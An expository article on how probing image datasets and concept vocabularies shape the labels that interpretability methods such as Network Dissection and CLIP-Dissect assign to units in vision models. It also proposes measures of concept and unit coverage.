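# Coverage of Probing Image Datasets and Concept Vocabularies in Interpreting Vision Models

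## Probing images, concept vocabularies and the labels they produce

A neural network for vision turns a picture into an answer through many layers of numbers, and training doesn't assign a meaning to most of them. One branch of interpretability research tries to work out the meanings afterwards, one component at a time. A researcher runs a collection of images through the network, notes which ones make a component respond strongly, and looks for a word that fits them. The resulting label, such as "this component detects dogs", depends on the images shown and the words allowed as well as on the network.

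A *unit* is any component that returns one number per image, called its *activation*. A single neuron does this directly. A channel of a convolutional network returns a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, which researchers pool into one number by taking the mean or maximum. The images shown to the model are the *probing dataset*, the list of allowed words is the *concept vocabulary*, and the highest-scoring word for a unit is its *label*.

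*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six probing images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. The vocabulary is "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". Each word's score is its *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. "Pet" scores 3/3, "dog" 2/3, "animal" 3/6 and "cat" 1/3, so the label is "pet", which is correct.

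Removing "pet" from the vocabulary leaves a gap in the words, and "dog" becomes the top label. Its score of 0.67 is fairly high, even though the label is wrong. Keeping the full vocabulary but removing the picture of the cat leaves a gap in the images instead. "Dog" and "pet" then both score 1, and nothing in the data can separate them.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the general procedure as

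$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D)$$

where $f$ is the unit, $C$ the vocabulary, $D$ the probing dataset and sim some measure of how well the concept's presence matches the unit's activation. Most labelling methods fit this form. They differ in the similarity measure and in how they find out which concepts each image contains.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for what units in convolutional networks respond to, using images in which the position of every concept was already known. They merged existing collections into one dataset, Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"). In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) count four sources: ADE20K for scenes, objects and parts, Pascal for objects and parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures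 Dataset. Bau and colleagues list five because they count two sets of Pascal annotations separately. They also automatically labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden keeps only concepts with at least 10 images, and the average number of images per concept is 38 for scenes and 1,703 for materials. The usual figure for the vocabulary is 1,197 concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the same work, gives that total beside a table whose categories add up to 1,376. The totals probably differ because some words belong to more than one category.

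For each unit the method then runs as follows.

1. Record the unit's grid of activations on every Broden image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of all grid positions in the whole dataset exceed.
2. Stretch each grid to the size of the annotations and keep the area above the threshold. This is the activation mask.
3. For each concept, compute the IoU between the activation mask and the area that the annotations mark as the concept. The sums run over the whole dataset, except that images without any label from the concept's category drop out.
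4. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If it exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

On the project page, Bau and colleagues show a "dog" unit in the residual network ResNet with an IoU of 0.216 and a "train" unit with 0.293. These are showcase examples, and the cut-off is far lower, at 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this value "surprisingly low" and objects that it is not explained. Even with this cut-off, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues had already argued that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a fair defence of comparisons between networks, which were their main interest, but a much weaker defence of relying on the label of a particular unit.

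Together, the two fixed numbers also prevent the method from assigning concepts that cover too much or too little of the dataset's area, even if they are named and carefully annotated in the probing images. If the activation mask covers 0.5% of that area, even a perfectly placed mask cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that fills more than 12.5% of the area (0.005/0.125 = 0.04) or less than 0.02% (0.0002/0.005 = 0.04). Excluding images in step 3 shifts these limits somewhat.

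### CLIP-Dissect

Bau and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as "the underlying data set", since a unit whose concept is absent from Broden will score badly. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues repeat the warning but refer to "the underlying vocabulary" instead. Both wordings are right because Broden pairs its words with outlined regions of its images, so adding either a word or an image requires people to outline more regions.

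*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) separates the choice of probing images from the choice of concept vocabulary by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors. CLIP is trained to bring an image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector measures how well the text fits the image. The probing images therefore need no human annotation.

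1. Compute a matrix $P$ with one row per probing image and one column per word. The entry $P_{i,j}$ is the product of image $i$'s vector and word $j$'s vector.
2. Run the probing images through the network under study and record the unit's activation on each, averaged over positions. This gives a vector with one number per image.
3. Compare the activation vector with each column of $P$, and return the word whose column matches best.

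Which word matches best depends on the similarity measure. Plain cosine similarity performs badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a measure they call SoftWPMI. It takes the 100 images with the highest activation, estimates how probable the word is as a description of all of them together, and subtracts a penalty for words that describe the top images of other units in the layer equally well. Without the penalty, a word that fits almost any picture would have an advantage.

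In CLIP-Dissect, the vocabulary is a text file and the probing dataset can be any folder of pictures. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words by default. A researcher can change the images while keeping the words fixed, or the reverse, to see which of the two changes a label. Network Dissection in its original form does not allow this experiment. However, CLIP-Dissect works only for images and words that CLIP handles well, and Oikarinen and Weng say it is likely to fail on astronomical images. It also discards the position of the activation within the image.

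Mask-based methods have since also become less dependent on the labels that come with the probing images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace human outlines with those of a segmentation model that can outline any concept the user types in. They probed 512 units of a scene classifier with ADE20K images and searched for logical combinations of up to three concepts. For the highest range of activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. Each set of explanations is scored on its own masks, so the comparison is not entirely clean, but nothing suggests that replacing human outlines makes the explanations much worse.

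### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A unit can also be a direction in a layer's activations, rather than a part that the network's designers built. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the *concept vector* as part of a method called TCAV. An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using one layer's activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and an image's position along it is a single number, like an activation. The analyst chooses the concept before finding the direction, so the vocabulary contains only the concepts the analyst thought to test. Whether the vector matches the concept depends on the images, and Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen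 set yields a vector. They guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and testing whether the results are consistent.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active *latents* drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one idea, whereas a neuron may mix several. Latents need labels just as neurons do, and the same procedure applies with the latent as $f$.

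### Shown or not, named or not

A concept that a unit responds to may or may not appear in the probing images, and the vocabulary may or may not include it. The table shows what the two methods return in each case.

| The concept is | Network Dissection returns | CLIP-Dissect returns |
|---|---|---|
| shown and named | the right label, if its IoU is the highest and above 0.04 | the right label, if CLIP links the word to the images |
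| shown, not named | a neighbouring concept, or no label | the closest word in the list |
| named, not shown | a different concept, or no label | sometimes the right word, by resemblance |
| neither shown nor named | a different concept, or no label | some other word |

A unit's label can be wrong even when the probing images show the concept it detects and the vocabulary names it. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect labels a unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "zebra", though the unit probably just detects stripes. This can happen because zebra pictures contain stripes and CLIP processes the whole picture.

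Network Dissection's human evaluation gives the clearest evidence that probing images can show concepts the vocabulary doesn't name. Bau and colleagues took units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for which people had agreed on a description, and asked raters whether the automatic label described each unit's top image patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions people had written for the same patches. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Broden's colour and texture concepts, which fit only a minority of first-layer units.

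When a concept is in the vocabulary but not in the probing images, its IoU under Network Dissection is zero because no image region contains it. The unit may still get a label. The threshold in step 1 is computed from the probing dataset, so 0.5% of positions exceed it whatever the images are, and the mask covers the areas that activate the unit most, even if the activation is weak. Those areas may overlap another concept enough for the unit to receive that concept's label. CLIP-Dissect can still assign the missing concept, because CLIP scores how well every word fits every image. It correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed units using a dataset with no dogs, but wrong labels produced this way look the same as correct ones.

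If a unit's concept is missing from both the probing images and the vocabulary, a method that always returns its best match will return a wrong label. Setting a minimum score helps a little. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off for SoftWPMI such that the labels above it averaged 0.75 on a human rating from 0 to 1. About 30% of units in a ResNet-18 scene classifier and 22% in a ResNet-50 object classifier scored at or below the cut-off, and they describe these units as having no simple explanation. Some may well have none, but a unit with a simple function could also score this low if the images never triggered it or the vocabulary could not express it, and the score does not distinguish these cases.

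### The final-layer test and AUC

Labelling methods are hard to compare because nobody knows the true label for most units. A classifier's output layer is the exception, because training forces each output unit to respond to one class. The unit for sea lions, for example, should receive the label "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng proposed the *final-layer test*, which runs a labelling method on these units as if their meaning were unknown and compares the labels with the class names.

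If the vocabulary contains the class names, the score is the share of output units whose label exactly matches their class name. CLIP-Dissect labelled 95.0% of a ResNet-50's output units correctly with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the vocabulary and its validation images as the probing dataset. Replacing SoftWPMI with cosine similarity, while keeping the same images and words, lowered this to 15.9%. On a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect got 58.05% right and Network Dissection 43.82%. Both methods used Broden's images and words, and the comparison covered only the 267 of 365 classes that Broden names.

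If the vocabulary lacks the class names, labels cannot match them exactly, so the score is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the label and the class name. These scores are comparable only when they come from the same text encoder. Network Dissection's labels for the ImageNet classifier score 0.69 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.30 with another encoder, mpnet.

The final-layer test probably overstates how well every method works. Final-layer units are the most certain to have a short name, and a method that labels them well may do worse on hidden units that respond to something nobody has a word for.

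*AUC* (area under the curve, also AUROC) measures how well a unit separates images that contain a concept from images that do not. It is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, computed as the share of all such pairs in which this happens. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. If the pet unit returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the first dog, the cat and the second dog, and less than 0.1 for the other animals, then "pet" has an AUC of 1, "dog" 7/8 and "cat" 4/5. "Cat" had an IoU of only 0.33, so AUC penalizes labels that are too narrow less than IoU does.

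AUC is even more lenient when concepts are rare. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by deleting a random half of a concept's labels, or adding spurious ones, and checking whether the score moved. Five metrics passed, including IoU, but AUC failed. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept and a unit ranks those 100 highest. Deleting half the labels lowers the IoU of the top 100 images from 1 to 0.5, but lowers the AUC only from 1 to about 0.997.

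The *base rate*, the share of images that contain the concept, also decides how far a measured AUC can stray by chance. Yan and colleagues bound the error, with probability $1-\delta$, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,|D|}}$$

where $\rho$ is the base rate and $|D|$ the number of images. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.03 at a base rate of 5% and 0.19 at a base rate of 0.1%. It grows with the vocabulary too, since more words give more chances for a lucky match: to hold for 20,000 words at once, all of them that rare, the 0.19 becomes 0.37.

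### Senses of "coverage"

The word "coverage" already has two other uses in this literature. One concerns how well an explanation fits, as in La Rosa and Gilpin's "activation coverage", the share of a unit's activations that fall inside the area the explanation describes.

Coverage also has a statistical meaning. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), it is the probability that a set of candidate concepts contains the true ones. Yan and colleagues use the word in the same way for unit labels. They resample the probing dataset 100 times, label the unit each time, and collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the runs. Under their assumptions, which include that the right concept is in the vocabulary, they can put a lower bound on the probability that the resulting set contains it. Resampling draws only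 from the existing images, so a concept missing from the probing dataset is missing from all 100 samples. A unit can therefore have high coverage in this sense even when its true concept is missing from both the images and the vocabulary.

Different coverage gaps need different measures. One measure, *concept coverage*, is the share of a stated list of concepts that appear in at least a chosen number of probing images. The list has to come from outside the dataset. Broden, for example, covers 100% of its own vocabulary at a minimum of 10 images, because its makers dropped every concept that appeared in fewer.

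*Unit coverage* is the share of a model's units that activate above a *reference level* on at least a chosen number of probing images. The reference level is a threshold fixed from a source other than the probing dataset being tested. Network Dissection's top 0.5% threshold cannot serve as the reference level because it is computed from the probing dataset itself, so every unit exceeds it whatever the images are.

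*Vocabulary coverage* is the share of a model's units for which the vocabulary contains an adequate label. It is the hardest of these to measure because someone has to decide what each unit responds to and which labels are adequate, such as whether "dog" is adequate for a unit that also responds to cats.

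## Counting the concepts in a probing dataset

As a formula, concept coverage is

$$\mathrm{coverage}(D; L, k) = \frac{\left|\{c \in L : n_c(D) \ge k\}\right|}{|L|}$$

where $D$ is the probing dataset, $L$ the list of concepts, $k$ the minimum number of images per concept, and $n_c(D)$ the number of images in $D$ that contain concept $c$. The dataset settles $n_c(D)$, but the researcher chooses $L$ and $k$, and these choices can move the result more than a change of dataset does.

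Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *SynthCLIP*, counted concepts in two collections of captioned web images, CC3M and CC12M, and in several collections of images that they had generated to train a CLIP model. Their list was a bank of more than 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and the lexical database WordNet. Dividing their counts by 500,000 gives these approximate coverages:

| Dataset | Images | k = 1 | k = 25 | k = 50 |
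|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M (web) | 3 million | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| SynthCI-3M (generated) | 3 million | 60% | 7% | 5% |
| CC12M (web) | 8.8 million | 26% | 10% | 7% |
| SynthCI-8.8M (generated) | 8.8 million | 68% | 46% | 11% |
| SynthCI-30M (generated) | 30 million | 70% | 48% | 38% |

If a concept counts as covered after one appearance, the 3 million generated images in SynthCI-3M cover nearly eight times as many concepts as the 3 million web images. With a minimum of 50 appearances, they cover only 1.6 times as many. Depending on the minimum, SynthCI-3M covers 60% of the concept bank or 5%.

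Coverage depends just as much on the concept list. Hammoud and colleagues also drew up a shorter list of the 40,000 concepts that occur in CC3M's captions. With the same images and a minimum of one, CC3M covers 8% of the full bank and 100% of the shorter list. Readers can therefore interpret a coverage figure only if they know both the list $L$ and the minimum $k$.

For labelling units, a sensible $L$ is the labelling method's concept vocabulary, because coverage is then the share of possible labels that can be tested with the images. A sensible $k$ depends on how precise the scores must be. By the bound of Yan and colleagues, an AUC measured on 10 images of a rare concept can be off by 0.43, and on 150 images by 0.11.

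### Deciding which images contain a concept

With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, a full count takes a billion yes-or-no decisions. People can make only a small fraction of them, so large counts rely on captions or another model.

Human annotators often miss concepts that are present in an image. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked online workers to mark which concepts from a list an image contained. The workers found on average 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, although their median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Trained annotators probably miss less, but merged datasets also have gaps that no annotator could prevent. For example, Broden's texture images have no object labels, so a dog in one of them isn't counted under "dog".

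Some labels are also wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a check on 170 concepts from a repackaged version of Broden that consists of image crops. The check used concept vectors to measure how well SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, separated images with each concept from those without it. The aim was to find concepts that SigLIP couldn't recognize, but manual inspection of the worst performers showed that the labels were wrong, and 27 of the 170 concepts were removed. The repackaging may have introduced some of these errors, so 16% is not a fair error rate for the original Broden. Milder errors may also remain among the other 143 concepts, because only the worst performers were inspected manually.

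Hammoud and colleagues counted concepts by searching every caption for the text of every concept, which takes almost no effort. The method misses concepts because captions usually leave out much of what a picture shows and may use different words for what they do mention. It can also find a concept that isn't there, such as "cat" inside "caterpillar", unless the search matches only whole words.

An experiment by Hammoud and colleagues unintentionally illustrates how much matching can miss. To test a CLIP model on concepts it had never seen, they picked ten that matching had not found in CC12M, including "rose", "crystal", "veggies" and "x-ray". It is hard to believe that 8.8 million web images show no roses. The model trained on CC12M correctly classified 44% of the test images for these concepts. Hammoud and colleagues call this remarkable for unseen classes and attribute it to similar concepts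 in the training data, such as "dress" for "sundress". A simpler explanation is that the model had seen at least some of the ten concepts and matching had missed them.

Captions can also lead to overcounting for generated images, because the caption is the prompt that produced the image and the image generator doesn't always follow it. In one published example, the caption mentions a bench but the picture has none. The high coverage of the SynthCI collections is based on their captions, so the images must cover somewhat less.

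A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can check the images directly for a concept. CLIP needs the least computation, but it gives each image-word pair a score rather than a yes or no, so the count depends on the chosen cut-off. Larger models can answer yes or no directly. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, using CLIP to rank the images for a concept and then Qwen3-VL to give a yes or no for those near the top. The counts are likely to be too small, because images that contain the concept but rank too low never reach the second step.

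The yes-or-no answers are most visibly wrong for broad properties of a scene. Golbari and colleagues also needed images without a given concept, and used the same model to confirm its absence. For "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast", some of the images that passed this check still clearly showed the concept.

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to count many concepts in one pass. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images and used each latent as a detector. For every concept in six annotated datasets, they chose the latent and threshold that worked best on training images, then tested them on new images. They compared this with a method in which one model captions an image and another checks whether the caption implies the concept. They scored both methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images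 that contain the concept) and recall (the share of images with the concept that the method flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Type of concept | Captions from BLIP-2 | Captions from LLaVA-NeXT | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Backgrounds | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Facial attributes | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
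| Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The written captions often use a generic term, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern, so they miss the specific concept. However, the comparison favours the latents, because Choi and Lim tuned the latents' thresholds on labelled images but did not tune the caption methods this way. Vision-language models have also improved since BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

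The latents can only detect what CLIP represents, which probably explains the low scores for textures and emotions, and they locate small objects less well because they work on a coarse grid of image patches. For specialist images, such as medical scans, Choi and Lim recommend training a new autoencoder. The latents also make a poor list $L$ if the autoencoder learned them from the probing dataset, because that dataset will then cover nearly all of them, just as Broden covers nearly all of its own vocabulary.

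Detector errors distort the counts of rare concepts most. The number of images a detector flags equals the true number times recall divided by precision, and precision falls as the concept gets rarer. Suppose that 5 of 50,000 images contain a concept, and that a detector finds all five but also flags one in every thousand of the others. It flags about 55 images, so with a minimum of 50 the concept counts as covered even though only five images contain it. The F1 scores above don't reflect this problem because they come from datasets in which the concepts are fairly common. Looking through the 55 flagged images corrects the count and takes a few minutes.

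### Published filters on Broden

Broden contains 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Many methods take their concepts from it, but they set different conditions for keeping a concept. *Net2Vec* (2018), which looks for concepts in combinations of units, drops eight scene concepts that have no images in Broden's validation split. IBD, which breaks a classifier's prediction down into concepts, keeps 660, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) required each concept to have enough images to train and test concept vectors, and kept 148.

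| Method or source | Categories | Condition | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | all six | at least 10 images | 1,197 |
| *Net2Vec* | all six | also at least one validation image | 1,189 |
| IBD | objects and "art" | at least 10 images | 660 |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | objects | at least 150 images, and at least 1% of the image area | 148 |

The categories change as the minimum number of images rises, so this column doesn't show the effect of the minimum alone. Broden has no "art" category, so "art" is probably a slip for "part". All of Broden's concepts have at least 10 images, so the minimum alone can't explain the fall from 1,197 to 660, but the change in categories can. *Net2Vec* has 682 concepts with outlined regions, which are the objects, parts, materials and colours. Removing the 11 colours and those of the 32 materials that are not also objects or parts leaves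 between 639 and 671 concepts, a range that includes 660.

The drop to 148 concepts at least partly reflects a stricter minimum. Broden has 584 object concepts, so the filter keeps about a quarter of them. Bau and colleagues report that the average object appears in 491 images, more than three times the minimum of 150. Most objects still fail the filter, which suggests that a few very common ones raise the average, although the condition on image area also removes some.

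A much larger share of material concepts meets the minimum sample count because each material has more images. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) sets the minimum between 100 and 300 samples, depending on the dataset, and keeps 26 of Broden's 32 material concepts.

The same minimum number of images can also keep a concept in one part of Broden and remove it from another. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of the 10,103 Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of the 19,733 ADE20K images (about 100). A minimum of 150 would therefore keep "dog" in Pascal but remove it from ADE20K, even though ADE20K is nearly twice as large.

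### Rare concepts and unseen ones

How many images it takes to cover a concept follows from how rare the concept is. If a share $p$ of all images contain it, a random sample of $N$ images contains it $pN$ times on average. The probability that the sample misses it altogether is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A sample of 50,000 images should contain a concept that appears in 1 in 10,000 images about 5 times, and has a 0.7% chance of missing it entirely. A concept that appears in 1 in 100,000 images should occur 0.5 times on average, and the chance of missing it is about 61%. If a vocabulary has 1,000 of these rarer concepts, the sample will lack about 600 of them, and a second sample of the same size will lack a partly different set of about 600.

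A higher minimum is much harder to meet. The more common of the two concepts, with 5 expected images, has only about a 3% chance of appearing in at least 10. For a 95% chance of finding the rarer concept at least once, a dataset needs about 300,000 images, and for the same chance of finding it at least ten times, it needs about 1.6 million.

The calculation assumes that the images are drawn independently and at random, which is true of few datasets. ImageNet's validation set also has 50,000 images, but its makers chose 50 for each of 1,000 classes, however rare the class is elsewhere. A concept that is just as common but isn't a class may not appear at all. Photographs also come in groups, such as many shots of one event, which raises the chance that a sample of a given size misses a concept.

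So far the list of concepts has come first and the count afterwards. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, concerns what a sample lacks when there is no complete list. Someone draws $N$ items at random and sorts them into types, and $N_1$ of the types turn up exactly once. The probability that the next item belongs to a type not yet seen is then about

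$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

If many concepts appear only once in a dataset, many others that are just as rare are probably missing. For example, suppose people describe a random set of images in their own words, producing 60,000 tags, and 1,800 words occur only once. About 3% of further tags (1,800/60,000) would then be new words. This estimates the share of future tags that would be new, not the number of missing concepts, which could be very large if each is very rare.

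The estimate would have several weaknesses if applied to images. Misspelled tags also tend to occur once, so they would make the dataset look less complete than it is. The formula assumes independent random draws, but tags from the same image depend on each other. Most importantly, the result applies only to further images from the same source, so a collection of holiday photographs could score very well and still contain no microscope slides.

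It is unclear whether anyone has applied the Good–Turing estimate to a probing dataset. The estimate requires the number of concepts that appear exactly once, but the published *SynthCLIP* counts only give the number that appear at least 1, 25 and 50 times. Anyone with the full counts could compute the estimate in a line of code.

### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts appear in exactly the same probing images, like "dog" and "pet" in the six-image example without the cat, we can't tell from those images which concept drives a unit, even if there are thousands of them. CLIP-Dissect might still label the unit with one of the words because CLIP scores them differently, but that choice would be evidence about CLIP rather than the unit.

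Determining whether a unit detects one concept or another requires images that contain one without the other. Choi and Lim found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle images show a beach and only 15% are underwater. If the 50 validation images for this class follow the same pattern, about 12 show the turtle away from a beach. Although all 50 count as turtle images, those 12 and images of beaches without turtles matter most for telling a turtle unit from a beach unit.

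Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, give a measure that makes such gaps visible. Their *class-conditioned concept coverage* is the share of images of a class $y$ that contain concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} a_{i,c}$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of images of class $y$, and $a_{i,c}$ is 1 if image $i$ contains the concept, 0 if it does not, and a value in between if the annotation is uncertain. Without the division by $n_y$, the sum is the number of images that show the class and the concept together, which they call the *effective support*. The overall frequency of a concept is the average of its per-class frequencies, weighted by class size. With ten classes of equal size, a concept in 10% of all images may therefore appear in every image of one class and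 in none of the others.

Ahammed and colleagues found low coverage (below 0.05) for 26.9% of class-concept pairs in CelebA (faces), 33.9% in Derm7pt (skin lesions) and 67.2% in CUB (birds). In CUB, 53.9% of pairs have no images at all. Many of these gaps probably can't be filled, since each bird species has one typical colouring. Whether the cause is the sampling or the birds themselves matters little for a probing dataset, because if every bird with a certain beak also has red wings, the photographs can't be used to tell the two features apart.

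Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a concept vector can detect a concept using only the things that co-occur with it. They trained a linear classifier on a ResNet-50's activations to recognize a concept such as "horse", using 50 images with it and 50 without. They then ran the classifier on further images with no labelled horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second classifier using these 50 images as its examples of horses. On new images, the second classifier did almost as well as the first, with an average accuracy over the 148 concepts of 74%, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

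A classifier can therefore achieve most of what the standard one does without any labelled example of the concept. The result has two caveats. The first classifier selected the training images for the second, so it may have passed on some of what it had learned about horses through lookalikes. Broden's labels also contain errors, so some of the wrongly accepted images may have contained a horse that the annotators missed. Even so, high accuracy is poor evidence that a concept vector represents the concept rather than its usual surroundings.

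The most developed treatment of both problems, too few images and too few contrasts, comes from brain research. Golbari and colleagues built BrainTRACE, which searches for regions of the human brain that respond to a given visual concept. Its data come from people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs in a brain scanner. The equivalent of a unit in a vision model is a *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue with one measured response per image.

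For each of 260 concepts, BrainTRACE counts the photographs that show the concept and the near misses, which are photographs of related things without the concept itself. The number of photographs showing a concept ranges from very few to nearly 200, with a considerable share of concepts near the bottom. For "person surfing", near misses include a man fishing, a beach and a wave. A language model proposes ten kinds of near miss per concept, but the dataset has few or no photographs for many of these kinds. Even a concept with many photographs can therefore lack the near misses needed to distinguish a response to the concept from a response to things that usually appear with it.

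The counts decide how to read a score. To measure whether a region is specific to a concept, BrainTRACE compares its response to the concept with its response to the near misses that activate it most. It also uses generated images and edited copies from which the concept has been removed, with a model that predicts the brain's response to them. The verdict then depends on the coverage as well:

| Coverage in the measured data | Strong evidence of specificity | Weak evidence of specificity |
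|---|---|---|
| High | accept with high confidence | reject |
| Low | promising, needs new experiments | inconclusive |

The rule also applies to units in a vision model. If a unit scores badly for "surfing" on a dataset with hundreds of surfers and many beaches without them, it probably doesn't detect surfing. The same score would be very weak evidence of this if the dataset had only three surfers.

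When Golbari and colleagues selected regions only for their strong responses to a concept, as earlier studies did, comparison with near misses showed that roughly 70% of the regions were not specific to it. For instance, a region that earlier work had linked to surfing probably responds to water, people or body posture. The test is strict because it uses the near misses with the strongest responses, and a near miss that contains the concept by mistake would make a genuine region fail.

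Far fewer concepts pass the near-miss test when it uses measured responses. Of 260 combinations of concept and person, 173 passed on generated images at the 5% significance level, and 47 passed on photographs. Golbari and colleagues point out that many of the others have too few photographs for a strict test. Low coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the responses to the generated images are predictions, and the search for the regions relied partly on the same kind of prediction.

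## Measuring how much of a model the images activate

A dataset can show thousands of concepts and still leave some units of a model almost inactive, because nobody knows in advance which concepts the units respond to. The direct check is to run the images through the model and count the units that respond strongly, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a strong response.

Network Dissection's threshold can't show how strongly the probing images activate a unit, because it is always set so that the top 0.5% of the unit's activations on those images exceed it. With 50,000 images and a 7 × 7 grid of activations for each, that is about 12,250 positions for every unit. If a unit detects microscopes and the dataset has none, its 12,250 highest activations may fall on kettles and door handles that barely activate it, but the method treats them just like a dog unit's responses to dogs.

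Methods that look at a fixed number of top images have the same flaw, since every unit has 100 top images even if none of them activates it much. Only units that return exactly zero almost everywhere are easy to spot, because their thresholds are also zero.

### The formula and an example

Unit coverage avoids the problem by taking each unit's threshold from somewhere else:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(D; r, \alpha, m) = \frac{\left|\{u \in U : \left|\{x \in D : a_u(x) \ge \alpha\, r_u\}\right| \ge m\}\right|}{|U|}$$

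Here $U$ is the set of units, $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ on image $x$, and $r_u$ is the unit's reference level. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, the fraction of $r_u$ that the activation must reach, and $m$, the number of images on which it must do so.

Take four units, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 1$:

| Unit | Reference level | Highest activation on the probing images | Ratio | Covered |
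|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 1.13 | yes |
| B | 8 | 7.5 | 0.94 | yes |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | no |
| D | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | no |

Unit coverage is 50%. Network Dissection's rule would give 100% on the same images, and C and D would then receive labels like the others. If C were labeled "kettle", the ratio of 0.20 would be a good reason to distrust the label.

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. Coverage is 25% if units must reach the full reference level, 75% if they must reach 40% of it, and 100% if they must reach 20%. Publishing the ratios, or at least their distribution, is therefore better than publishing a single percentage. A larger $m$ prevents one unusual image from making a unit count as covered.

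There doesn't seem to be an agreed definition of unit coverage for probing datasets. Software testers have several competing measures much like the formula above. A published figure therefore means little without the source of $r$ and the values of $\alpha$ and $m$.

### Where the reference level comes from

The natural source is the model's training data, since the units took shape on those images. The simplest level is the highest activation that any training image produces, but this level is unfair to a smaller dataset. If $N$ probing images and $M$ training images come from the same source, the highest activation overall is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the probability that a probing image produces it is

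$$\frac{N}{N+M}$$

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images equal about 4% of its roughly 1.28 million training images in number. With $\alpha = 1$, the validation images would cover about 4% of units, even though they show the same 1,000 classes as the training images.

A quantile avoids this problem. If 1 in 1,000 training images exceeds the level, about 50 of 50,000 similar images should exceed it, so a unit is unlikely to miss a minimum of $m = 10$ by chance. However, a quantile fails for units with rare concepts. A concept that appears in 1 in 100,000 images appears in about 13 of the 1.28 million training images, but the level is set at the 1,280th-highest activation, which comes from an image without the concept. Other images without the concept can also exceed the level, so the unit can count as covered even if its concept never appears. Network Dissection's threshold has a more severe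 form of this flaw.

A reasonable compromise is to average the ten highest training activations, set $\alpha$ well below 1, and compute a baseline. The baseline is the coverage of a random set of training images, equal in size to the probing dataset and not used to set the level. If the random set covers 90% of units and the probing dataset covers 60%, the 30-point gap comes from the images' content, not their number.

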